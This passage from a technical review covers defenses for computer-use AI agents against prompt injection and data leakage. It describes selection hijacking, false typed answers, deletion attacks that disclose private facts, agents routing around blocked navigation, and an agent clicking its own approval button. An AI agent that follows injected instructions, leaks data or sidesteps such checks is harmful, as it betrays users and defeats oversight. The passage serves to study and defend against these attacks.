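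The average loss is small, but results differed widely between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the undefended agent on all four sites, by 20.4 percentage points on the administration pages and 6.2 on GitLab. With Opus 5, its largest loss on a single site was 13.4 points. Gemini's gains on the administration pages and GitLab alone imply that the other two models lost more than five points on average.

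Choudhary and colleagues suggest that splitting the work among several models helped on crowded pages. Another possible reason is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the targets in every Secure-CUA run, whereas each undefended agent had to find its own. Gemini may have done better simply because another model chose where to click. If so, the average understates how much the security measures reduce performance, and a fairer comparison would give the undefended agents the same help.

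Secure-CUA used about 414,000 tokens per task, 10% more than the undefended agent, and took about 426 seconds, roughly three times as long. Choudhary and colleagues think running independent queries at the same time could reduce the delay.

Only 19.6% of the programs queried hidden content, so in about four steps out of five the planner worked from the visible parts of the screen alone. The programs still made 11 queries per task on average, because a single program can query many boxes. The three models used queries somewhat differently:

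| Model | Programs with a query | Queries per task | Share of queries for free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.8% | 10.8 | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.2% | 13.4 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 8.9 | 61.5% |

Overall, 47.6% of queries requested free text, which UCM can't return without the user's approval. On the administration pages, the share exceeded 75% with every model. These figures support using opaque references, but they probably overstate how often a task requires them. In an example from the planner's instructions, the program requests a username as free text and then compares it with a name it already has. UCM could instead use a yes-or-no query to check whether the name matches.

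None of the 6,000 runs contained an attack. Choudhary and colleagues attacked CaMeL-CUA, but they report no attacks on Secure-CUA because they consider it secure by design under their assumptions. The runs therefore show that the agent remains useful, but the case for its security depends on the theorem and on correct labels. The theorem assumes that no labels are missing and that the runtime has no programming errors. Attack tests could reveal either problem, though they couldn't prove the system secure.

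### Wrong answers of the right type

In Bob's refund task, the planner would write a program that clicks Refund if the customer's message reports damage and Close otherwise. If a customer whose bowl arrived late but undamaged tricks the quarantined model into answering "yes" when asked about damage, the agent refunds her. This run satisfies generation integrity, because the answer affected the action only through the branch the planner wrote. It also satisfies grounding integrity, because the agent clicked the intended button.

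Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't guarantee correct answers. *L3M* (2026), which describes a similar reader restricted to three possible words, also notes that the restriction limits the page's influence, "not whether the answer is right". Such errors could be common under attack. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested a plain agent of the CaMeL-CUA type. Their attacks, most of which used false data, succeeded in 89.5% of cases. The vision model was small and open, so a stronger one might resist better.

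Even copying Bob's review can go wrong, because the quarantined model has to transcribe it and might shorten the text or follow an instruction to return something else. The runtime also cuts text answers off at 4,000 characters, so a longer review would arrive incomplete. Software could make an exact copy by taking the text directly from the page, without using a model.

One false answer does less damage when the agent combines many answers. UCM analyzes each hidden element in a separate call, so an instruction in one of 50 reviews can't change how the model reads the others. An attacker would have to control a large share of the reviews to make a product look much better than it is.

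### Choosing among hidden items

This protection disappears when the agent must pick one item from a list. Suppose Bob asks the agent to invite a colleague to one of his GitLab projects. The project names are untrusted, so UCM's planner sees a column of boxes in their place. It queries each box in turn to check whether it is the right project, and acts on the first "yes". One false "yes" is enough to make the agent invite the colleague to an attacker's project.

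Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking. They looked for examples by having a model play an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any answer of the right type. Most of the attacks it found would only have made the agent fail its task. Two would have caused security problems: the agent acting on the wrong project, and the agent giving the wrong person access to the right one. A real attacker would also have to predict the user's task and fool the quarantined model with little more than a project name or a username.

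Secure-CUA has the same weakness. Its planner's instructions include a loop that queries each post for its author and clicks the first post whose author's username matches. Comparing the name in code is safer than asking a model whether it matches, because an attacker would have to make the model misreport the name. But the loop still stops at the first match. Nikolić and colleagues suggest querying all the candidates at once and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. This should catch an impostor listed next to the real item, but not one that appears alone.

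Current models can make this kind of mistake even without masks. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks on Anthropic's models with the company's usual safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both times sending a sales report to a stranger whose email address resembled a colleague's.

### Labels and programs beyond the web

Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labeling rules by hand. They suggest that other systems could supply the labels automatically, but automatic labeling may be the least secure part of the design. Seip and colleagues tested UCM's automatic method on 115 web screens they had labeled themselves. It left 36.7% of the untrusted free-text elements visible with one model and 44.1% with another. Some of these misses reflect different definitions of untrusted content, because Seip and colleagues count anything an outsider can change,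 while Nikolić and colleagues use a narrower definition. Even so, the method misses far too many elements to satisfy a theorem that requires every attacker-controlled element to be labeled correctly.

Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, starts with everything hidden. It left no untrusted free text visible on any of their 160 test screens. But when they applied rules written for one kind of page to another kind on the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free-text elements became visible. A forum's front page and its discussion pages may therefore need separate rules.

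SA-CUA takes its labels from the accessibility tree and can mask desktop programs such as LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird, while UCM and Secure-CUA currently handle only web pages. Even when an answer is well-typed, SA-CUA requires independent evidence, such as an entry in the user's contact book, before the planner can read or act on a hidden value.

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in Seip and colleagues' tests, but it completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. On 99 tasks from UCM's ten websites, it completed about 50%, compared with about 91%. On a small set of OSWorld desktop tasks, it completed 30.6% or 38.9%, depending on the planner, compared with 58.3%. Email was especially difficult. In Thunderbird tasks where an attacker had planted a false value, SA-CUA completed only 8% with one planner and 36% with the other, mostly because it couldn't find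 acceptable evidence for the values it needed.

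## When may untrusted or secret data be let through?

SA-CUA left most of its email tasks unfinished because it required independent evidence. Looser rules would have let it finish more, but would also have let more false values through. The same tradeoff arises whenever a system endorses untrusted data or declassifies a secret, and attackers will look for ways to exploit these exceptions.

### Four parts of a release rule

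Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, reviewed the many definitions of permitted release that researchers had proposed for ordinary programs. They sorted them by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. If Bob lets his agent answer customers' questions about deliveries, his rule should cover all four:

| Dimension | Rule for Bob's agent | What could happen without it |
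|---|---|---|
| What | Release the delivery date and nothing else from the order | The agent also gives out the address |
| Who | Bob's rule selects the order, and the text of the message does not | A stranger asks about someone else's parcel |
| Where | Type the date only into that customer's own conversation | The date appears in a public comment |
| When | Answer only after the customer has signed in | Anyone can pose as the customer |

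A rule that covers only one dimension can fail in another. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. This rule limits what the shop releases, but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can request different digits each time could learn all 16 digits after four purchases.

They also propose that a permitted release should never hide another leak. That is hard to guarantee when a language model writes the reply, because it may have read the whole order and could put the address in the same message as the date. It is safer for ordinary code to insert the date into a fixed sentence.

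The same four dimensions apply to endorsement. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a file path or a time interval, but the value stays untrusted until trusted code has put it in a standard form and checked it against the policy. The code then releases the value for one type and one destination field, so a number released for an order's quantity field could not be used in a payment's amount field.

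### When the attacker controls the exception

Strangers write much of what a computer-use agent reads, so they may be able to influence what it releases. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition against this, called robust declassification. An attacker who changes untrusted data must not learn more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails the condition:

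```
p := u * s
```

Here p is public, s is secret, and u is an untrusted number that starts at zero. Someone who only watches sees that p is zero and learns nothing about s, but if they change u to 1, they see s itself.

Bob's delivery rule can fail in the same way. If the agent takes the order number from the message, a stranger can get a customer's delivery date by supplying that customer's order number. A check on the type of data would not prevent this, because delivery dates are allowed. The agent should find the order through the sender's account, which the shop's server has verified.

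Even then, the customer decides whether any release happens, which the strict condition forbids. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a weaker version, qualified robustness, which allows limited influence through data the system has endorsed. Here, the system would endorse the fact that a signed-in customer has asked about her own order.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) sets a matching condition for endorsement, called transparent endorsement, under which secrets must not affect what the system endorses. Kanniwadi and Myers explain it with a sealed-bid auction. One bidder can't read his rival's bid, but a faulty auction program lets him set his own bid to the rival's plus one, so he wins at the lowest possible price. They call this mauling, which means changing data in a way that depends on other data, including data the attacker can't see.

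Language models could make mauling easy. If Bob's agent gives a quarantined model two suppliers' private quotes in a single call, text in one quote could make the model report a price based on the other. Reading each quote in a separate call, as UCM does with hidden elements, prevents this.

Kanniwadi and Myers express these conditions in a single form. A program p is secure if, for every real attacker A, some weaker attacker A′ could have achieved the same result:

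for every A there is an A′ such that Behavior(p, A) = Behavior(p, A′)

Behavior covers both the program's trusted outputs and anything the attacker can reveal. The conditions differ only in which powers A′ lacks:

| Condition | What the weaker attacker cannot do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Read anything or change anything |
| Robust declassification | Change anything |
| Transparent endorsement | Read anything or maul |
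| Nonmalleable information flow | Maul |

An attacker might also try to steer a program into a branch that endorses data. *The LLMbda Calculus* guards against this by joining the endorsed value's label with the program-counter label, so the value stays untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement.

### How much a typed answer can carry

Many of these exceptions take the form of a typed answer from a quarantined model. If n different answers are possible, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits, and k answers carry at most the sum:

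total ≤ log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 |
| A 32-bit integer | about 4.3 billion | 32 |
| 20 characters from a set of 64 | 64²⁰ | 120 |

This limits both how much an attacker's text can influence the planner and how much of a secret can leak. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same calculation to messages from a manipulated model, but allows one outcome beyond the permitted values. An extra outcome matters most for types with few permitted values. If a yes-or-no query can also fail, and the planner learns that it failed, there are three outcomes and the limit is about 1.6 bits.

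UCM's planner may ask five questions about each hidden element. Five yes-or-no answers carry at most 5 bits, and five choices among ten options carry about 16.6 bits. Five 32-bit integers could carry 160 bits, as much as 20 ordinary characters of text, so the range the planner sets for each number matters.

Repeated questions can also reveal a secret one bit at a time. Suppose Bob's agent will tell a supplier whether a wholesale price is above any figure the supplier names. If the price is a whole number of cents up to $100, the supplier can halve the range with each question and find the price in 14 questions. If the agent only confirmed or denied exact guesses, finding the price could take almost 10,000. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that an equality test can eventually reveal the whole secret, but much more slowly.

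A system can keep a running total of how much data may have leaked. The monitor in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) gives each destination a budget of bits and delays or cancels suspicious messages when the budget runs out. The budget refills over time, so it limits how fast data can leak but not the total amount. If it refilled at ten bits a day, a 16-digit card number (about 53 bits) could leak in six days.

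### Why one bit can be enough

The number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of how much harm a false answer can do. Suppose Bob's agent reads two claims from suppliers. For the first, the quarantined model returns the amount of a postage refund, in whole dollars from $0 to $50. That answer carries up to 5.7 bits, and a false one costs Bob at most $50. For the second, the model returns yes or no on whether an $8,000 invoice is for goods that Bob ordered, and the agent pays if the answer is yes. This answer carries one bit, but a false yes can cost Bob $8,000.

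In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) define security by how much influence exceptions give an attacker. They separate what the attacker can learn from how the attacker can affect trusted data. A simple version of this test for an agent is to assume that the attacker chooses every typed answer, then check whether the worst permitted result is acceptable. The postage refund would probably pass. The invoice fails, so the agent should also require a matching order in Bob's own records.

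The number of bits let through still matters for protecting secrets and for keeping hidden instructions away from the planner, but it can't be used to measure financial risk.

### Designing the answer in advance

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested typed answers on tasks where the planner needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025). The quarantined model may return much the same types of answer as in UCM, but the application's designer chooses the fields for each task in advance. Free text can pass only as an opaque variable.

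The shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent turns emails into a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed slots, and keeps the meeting's description in an opaque variable. The bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the work needed, and a list of suspicious places in the code.

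| Agent | Tasks completed without the defense | With the defense | Attack success without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were instructions added to the untrusted text, which the planner never received, so the zeros are expected. The first two agents lost nothing because a few numbers or time slots held all the information they needed. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the useful detail in a written bug report, and they needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked.

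The list of suspicious places also carries far more information than a yes-or-no answer. Each entry has a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, that is about 33 bits per entry, so ten entries could carry 330 bits. Jacob and colleagues advise capping lists at a small length to stop attackers from encoding text in them.

These defenses aren't designed to stop false answers. A dishonest bug report could point the agent to working code and label it faulty. Taking the median protects the shopping agent from a few false reviews, but it doesn't help when there is only one email or one bug report.

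### Ways out of a blocked action

Jacob and colleagues' designer has to foresee what each task will need. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, instead ask what an agent can do after a label check has blocked it. They prove that reading more data can never unblock an action that failed a trust or audience requirement, because every join leaves the label the same or makes it more restrictive. APPA's monitor therefore searches for permitted ways out and offers them to the agent:

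- A ruling allows one exact call. A fixed rule, a person or another model can issue it, within limits the operator has set. It changes no labels, and the agent can't use it again.
- A sanitizer is an approved program that makes a cleaner version of some data. In one test, the agent had to send the name of a new employee's mentor without revealing anything else in her personnel file.
- A cast assigns a label to data from an unlabeled tool. APPA lets the agent work with such data until a check needs the missing label. The operator sets the most permissive label that the cast may assign, and if no cast applies, the action stays blocked.
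- A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that reads the untrusted data. The main agent fixes the form of the answer before the branch starts, and the form can't include free text. Software checks the answer and discards the branch's transcript.

A branch would help with Bob's task of recording his supplier's delivery day and publishing new opening hours. The branch could read the email and return one of the seven days of the week, which carries at most 2.8 bits. The main agent's context would stay clean, so the agent could still publish the hours. It could also enter the day in the calendar if the operator had decided to trust such an answer.

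The branch starts with the main agent's label. If it started with a clean label, the main agent could use the branch to release secrets it had already read. The branch and the main agent also share the outside world, and APPA doesn't undo what a branch does there. This is awkward for an agent that works from a screen, because if the branch leaves the email open, the main agent's next screenshot will include it. The system would have to give the branch a separate window, or close or mask the email before that screenshot.

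APPA can also enforce rules about when a release may happen. In one test, the agent must log legal clearance before it sends contract terms to a client. In another, it may send a release code only once. Before each tool call runs, APPA checks the label the call would produce. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step could leak the file before the label changed.

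Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 attack tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the checks on. On AgentThreatBench, agents with APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. Undefended agents completed 83.3% to 97.5%, but up to 67% of the attacks on them succeeded. On Bench-Corp, agents with APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks.

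With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, removing branches lowered completion from 88% to 56.5%. Removing the agent's ability to use the suggested remedies lowered it to 35%. Still, no attacks succeeded in either case, so the branches and remedies made the agent more useful without weakening its protection in these tests.

The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks. If all the runs were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 0.2%. With 44 independent samples, the limit would be about 6.6%. Bench-Corp also favors APPA because Kravchenko and colleagues designed it to test APPA's own mechanisms. Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp's tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through, but their policies left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as limits on exact recipients.

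A branch can still return a false answer in the permitted form. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the operator to decide whether to trust it, so the worst-case test for Bob's invoice applies here too.

### Disclosure by omission

Limiting the form of an answer protects secrets only if the system recognizes everything that can serve as an answer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a leak in which the agent writes nothing secret. An outsider shares a list of claims about a person, some true and some invented, and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The agent has access to the person's records and deletes the invented claims. The outsider can then tell that the remaining claims are true.

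Each decision to keep or delete an entry can leak up to one bit, so a list of 20 claims can leak up to 20 bits. On a screen, each deletion is a click on a Delete button, so the leak is entirely an implicit flow.

The agent's prompt required it to get the owner's consent before answering any request for information, but the attack still leaked 75.6% of the private items. The agent treated the task as tidying up a document, so it never asked for consent. Two other attacks exploited the same weakness. Earlier attacks, which used false claims of consent, had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0%.

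FlowSeal, the defense introduced in the same paper, moves the check outside the agent's conversation, so the agent can't skip it by misunderstanding its task. An interceptor, ordinary code between the agent and its tools, checks the destination before the agent writes or shares anything. It allows recipients the owner trusts and blocks those the owner has banned. For anyone else, a separate model that can't see the conversation compares the output with the protected records and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

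| Attack | Private items leaked with consent rules in the prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to contribute to a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asking the agent to delete incorrect records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Making the request in one channel and receiving the data in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the agent with these consent rules. Simpler consent rules allowed 75.9%, but leaked 54.7% of the items in the deletion attack. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, that attack leaked 34.7% with an earlier defense and nothing with FlowSeal. FlowSeal added about 1.7 cents per run in the main tests and made runs about 37% slower.

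### Letting a model judge the release

FlowSeal's results depend heavily on the model that makes the final decision. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because the simulated owners ignored its requests for permission. With a rule that always approved, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of the items. FlowSeal's security proof explicitly excludes cases in which the model wrongly returns "SAFE".

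A 2.3% chance of a leak is low for a single run, but the chance of at least one leak over 30 independent attempts would be about 50%. The checker's main weakness was paraphrased secrets, and the researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each pass the check.

The tests didn't cover prompt injection, a serious gap for an agent that reads strangers' text. The checking model doesn't receive the conversation, but it does receive the proposed output, which may include text from an outsider, such as the list of claims. That text could influence the verdict, so the design doesn't satisfy robust declassification.

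The verdict can itself leak a bit of information if the model blocks a correct guess about a secret but allows an incorrect one. FlowSeal instructs the model to block anything that confirms or denies a protected fact. This should help, but only if the model treats false guesses the same way as true ones.

*Agent libOS* (2026) gives models a smaller role, letting them block a release or refer it for further review but not approve it. Approval requires a separate authorization that works once, for a particular agent, destination and content. A model's mistake can therefore make the agent less useful, but can't create a permission. The disadvantage is that anything the labels forbid needs approval from a rule or a person.

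APPA takes a middle position by letting a model issue rulings within fixed limits. That seems reasonable for small refunds or routine replies, where the operator could tolerate the worst ruling those limits allow. For the $8,000 invoice, a model's judgment should not be the only evidence.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the last resort when the system has neither a suitable rule nor independent evidence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns of fatigue and also that attackers can deceive the person who answers the requests. Better planning can reduce the number of requests, as PRUDENTIA did with GPT-5, but it doesn't make each answer more reliable.

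The person also needs to know something that the system doesn't. Bob knows whether he ordered 40 bags of clay, but he can't tell whether a twelve-digit account number belongs to his supplier unless he compares it with an earlier invoice. A useful request would show him where the number came from and whether it differs from the one he paid last time.

Bob may also be the wrong person to ask. Sabelfeld and Sands describe labels that record who owns each piece of data, so that only the owner can permit its release. Under this rule, a customer would have to approve the release of her own address. FlowSeal asks the owner for consent, but in tests it completed only 32.7% of the legitimate disclosures, while four other defenses completed between 61.0% and 85.6%. The simulated owners had instructions to consent whenever the agent asked, but FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, so some owners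 never had the chance to give it.

APPA ties each ruling to one exact call, so the agent needs a new ruling if it changes the recipient or the amount. This limits the damage from one careless approval but again leads to frequent approval requests. Bob could reserve such approvals for payments and private data and use fixed rules for the rest.

A computer-use agent can click on almost anything that Bob can, so if the approval window appears on the same desktop, the agent could press Approve itself. The window has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on Bob's phone, and trusted software has to generate its description from the exact action that will run. If the agent wrote the description, Bob might approve an action that sounded harmless while the system carried out a different one.

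## How can a click or a keystroke be checked against a policy?

An approval window can describe an action accurately only if the software can determine what the action will do. A tool call such as `send_email(to=address, body=summary)` specifies its effect and recipient, but `click(246, 1023)` specifies only a point on the screen. Keystrokes are also ambiguous, because Enter starts a new line in one field and sends the message in another.

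Suppose Bob's rule is that his agent may place orders only below $50. A click doesn't include the order or its price, so it can't be checked against the rule. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. A rule that allowed clicks only at (246, 1023) would make no sense, because the same point means different things on different sites and screens. Restricting the agent's navigation command doesn't work either. In the paper's preliminary tests, when an agent could not open Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

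The system therefore has to translate the click into an effect before it can apply the rule. It can do this at several places between the mouse pointer and the website's server. If Bob's agent clicks "Place order" on a supplier's site, each place offers different information:

| Place of the check | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Page element | a button that submits the checkout form, and whose code created it | what the server will do with the form |
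| Web request | an order sent to the supplier's server | actions that send no ordinary web request |
| Site | an action on the supplier's site | which action it is |
| Operating system | a click in the browser's window | what is inside the page |
| Application function | the code behind the button, and the user's purpose | functions that nobody has mapped |

### The page element and the moment of the click

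*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, which, like Prismata, applies its rules to page elements. INTACT builds on rules that browsers already enforce. A link can open a page and a button can submit a form, but an ordinary heading can do neither, so INTACT rejects a click on a heading regardless of its text. It also records which script created or changed each element, and asks the user before acting on a third party's element. It needs its own records because when an advertiser's script writes into a shop's page, the browser attributes the result to the shop. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's attribution was wrong for 58.7% of third-party elements.

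INTACT's planner receives one page element at a time and a log of earlier steps, but no other element's text. An instruction in an advertisement can therefore lead to a click on the advertisement, but not on the order button. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past this planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most cause a consent request. Isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

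INTACT trusts everything the site's own server delivers, including Bob's customer reviews. A review's text still can't affect the decision about another element, but a link inside the review wouldn't count as third-party content.

An element can also change after the agent has looked at it. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on ten desktop tasks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed during this gap, and every agent failed in at least one way. Agents that named an element often still acted on the right one after the layout changed, while those that used coordinates clicked whatever had moved to that position. Naming the element didn't help when a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit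 had decided to buy it.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to monitor the page while the model plans and cancel the action if anything relevant changes. This shortens the unprotected gap to roughly a tenth of a second. It could also block many harmless clicks, because a rotating advertisement also counts as a change.

### Checking the web request

ceLLMate applies the policy when the browser sends a request to the server. An order on Amazon produces a request to a particular address, whichever clicks led to it. Meng and colleagues want developers to publish an "agent sitemap" that gives each such request a name, such as PlaceOrder. The check then works as follows:

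1. A language model reads the user's task and the descriptions of the site's policies, but no web content. It selects the fewest policies that the task needs and fills in details such as a $50 limit. The user confirms them.
2. A browser extension intercepts every request, looks up its name and applies the policies.
3. If the request doesn't contain the order total, the extension reads it from the checkout page.
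4. An optional counter stops the agent from getting around the limit with two $49 orders.

The three models tested chose the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category. When they also had to extract details from shopping tasks, accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%, so the user's confirmation still matters.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The researchers chose attacks that required forbidden actions, so the result shows that the extension enforces its policies but not how many real attacks those policies would stop. ceLLMate made a browsing test take 7.25% to 15% longer.

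The extension doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It also doesn't check the content of permitted comments. ceLLMate adds no protection against actions that the sitemap omits. The sitemap for GitLab covered 51 project operations, and someone would have to update it as the site changed.

### Limiting the agent to certain sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a coarser boundary, "agent origin sets", which Google announced in December 2025. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to separate sites. For each task, a gating function that receives no web content decides which origins are relevant. Some of these are read-only for the agent, and on others it may also click and type. The design keeps content from all other origins away from the model, and lets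 data from the readable origins go only to those where the agent may click and type.

The first version tracked only the writable set, and Parker reports no measured results. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) does show that the problem is real. It examined seven browsers with built-in agents. In the least restrictive cases, a malicious site whose prompt injection succeeded could use the agent to reach another site's content, which browsers normally prevent.

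Origin sets can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within one site. Bob's product form and his customers' reviews have the same origin, so a review that makes the agent change a product's title crosses no origin boundary. To catch bad actions within a site, Chrome also uses a separate model to review each proposed action without seeing unfiltered page content, and the browser tries to get the user's permission before purchases, payments and messages.

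### The operating system and the application's functions

The operating system can monitor every program's windows, files and network connections, but it handles a web page only as pixels in a window. Xu tested a check that compares the screen and the list of windows just before each click. It caught all 180 attacks that used new or rearranged windows, but almost none of those that changed the page invisibly. The check added a delay of less than 0.1 seconds. The attacker in these tests could already run programs on the user's desktop, and so had much more power than someone who can only post a review.

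*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, an operating-system service whose policies draw on knowledge of the application and are prepared before the agent runs. For a graphical program, a language model searches the source code for the functions that run when someone presses a button or fills in a field. It then writes a policy for each security-sensitive function and each likely purpose. For example, if the user wants to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete only sufficiently old files in temporary folders, but if the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must name that file.

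When the agent proposes a click, CSAgent finds the element at those coordinates, then the function behind it, then the policy for the user's purpose. Ordinary code checks the policy's conditions. In tests on Android programs, CSAgent allowed 1.21% of actions that didn't match the user's request, compared with 5.09% for a system that wrote policies during the task. These tests paired requests with unsuitable actions and did not attack a running agent. On AgentDojo's text tools, actual injection attacks succeeded in 1.97% of cases with CSAgent, down from 47.18% without a defense.

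Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks across three benchmarks. This is based on a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the benchmark with the lowest failure rate. An ordinary average gives about 98.9%. CSAgent reduced task completion by 9.33% and increased running time by 6.83% on average, although the increase on AgentDojo was 48%. A larger obstacle is that its method for graphical programs needs their source code, so commercial developers would have to analyze their own programs.

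### Several routes to one effect

A policy that covers only clicks may be useless if the agent can do the same thing without clicking. Suppose Bob lets his agent share a price list with his accountant and nobody else. The agent could share it through the Share menu, a typed command, a script or the storage service's programming interface. A check on the Share menu alone would miss the other three methods.

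One solution is to attach the permission to the resource that the click or keystroke affects. In AC4A, a framework from Sharma and Grossman (2026), a permission pairs a resource with an action, such as writing to the calendar for October 15, 2026. The application's developers map both page elements and API calls to these resources, so the same permission applies whether the agent uses the page or the API. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with case studies, but the protection depends on a correct mapping.

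Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, argue in an October proposal that sharing a policy between routes is not enough. Bob might approve a share in a dialog that grants permission to view, while the equivalent command grants permission to edit by default. Their protocol therefore ties each approval to one route:

1. The operator lists every route and draws its path to the point where the effect becomes permanent. Every path π must cross a checkpoint: V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅. Here V(π) is the set of points on the path, and Cut is the set of checkpoints.
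2. When the agent proposes an action, software for that route converts it into a standard record. Its ten fields include the operation, resource, recipient and type of data.
3. The policy judges the record without considering the route. If it allows the action, the system issues a single-use ticket. The ticket is valid only for this route, record and permission, the current version of the file, and the history of earlier actions.
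4. Just before the effect, the system creates the record again and checks it against the ticket. If the agent has switched from the menu to the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent must apply for a new one.
5. The service that carries out the action returns a receipt. If no valid receipt arrives, the system reports the outcome as unknown, and it never lets the same request take effect twice, even by another route.

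The history prevents the agent from splitting a forbidden action between routes. If the agent reads a confidential file through a window and then sends the contents to an outsider through a tool, the protocol treats the two steps together as a disclosure that needs its own permission.

The evaluation combined 12 kinds of effect with five interfaces, giving 60 routes. A guard on one interface made the right decision in 33.3% of the 1,732 scenarios, a shared policy in 83.1%, and the full protocol in 100%. The shared policy missed 96 switches between routes, 96 changes of state and 100 forbidden combinations.

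These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang included. For example, the single guard's 576 correct decisions equal the 480 permitted actions plus the 96 forbidden ones that used the guarded interface. The test used no live agent or real application, so the perfect score shows that the protocol follows its own rules, not that it would stop every attack. The test also started with structured records, such as a completed form and the name of its submit function. A real system would first have to translate the agent's clicks into these records.

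The guarantee covers only the routes on the operator's list. A free-form shell command could do almost anything, so Zhu and Wang advise either replacing shell access with a limited set of typed operations or leaving it outside the guarantee. An agent with an unrestricted terminal could still bypass the protocol.

### What clicks disclose

All these checks focus on actions that change something. But a site can also record what the agent clicks, how far it scrolls and which filters it selects, so these actions are sinks for confidential data even when they change nothing. Kolluri and colleagues' rules let an agent scroll freely, which is reasonable for integrity, but scrolling can still leak a secret.

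In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents requests that included personal details the task didn't need. For example, an agent looking for glucose test strips might also know that the user was divorced. It could reveal this by typing it into the search box or by clicking a product labeled "Divorce Party". The experiment covered 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay over 1,080 runs, with no attacker.

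A filter that checked only typed text would have missed most of the disclosures that GPT-4o made on Amazon with the Browser-Use framework. The agent made 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and other navigation and 182 by typing. Including disclosures that an observer would have to infer, which were more often typed, brings the totals to 950 and 507. On eBay, the same agent made more explicit disclosures by typing (58) than by navigating (28), so the fivefold difference that Roh and colleagues emphasize does not hold on every site. Some of the disclosed details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, were harmless, and the models are now old.

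In a small test with 13 invented users, a warning in the prompt not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked much better, and improved task completion by up to 17.9 percentage points. Removing them early also suits information-flow control, because once a secret is in the agent's context, the join rule marks every later click as secret, and a strict policy would stop the agent from using any outside site. Origin sets wouldn't prevent these disclosures, because the agent has to click on the shop's site to do its task.

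### Permission to act and permission to choose

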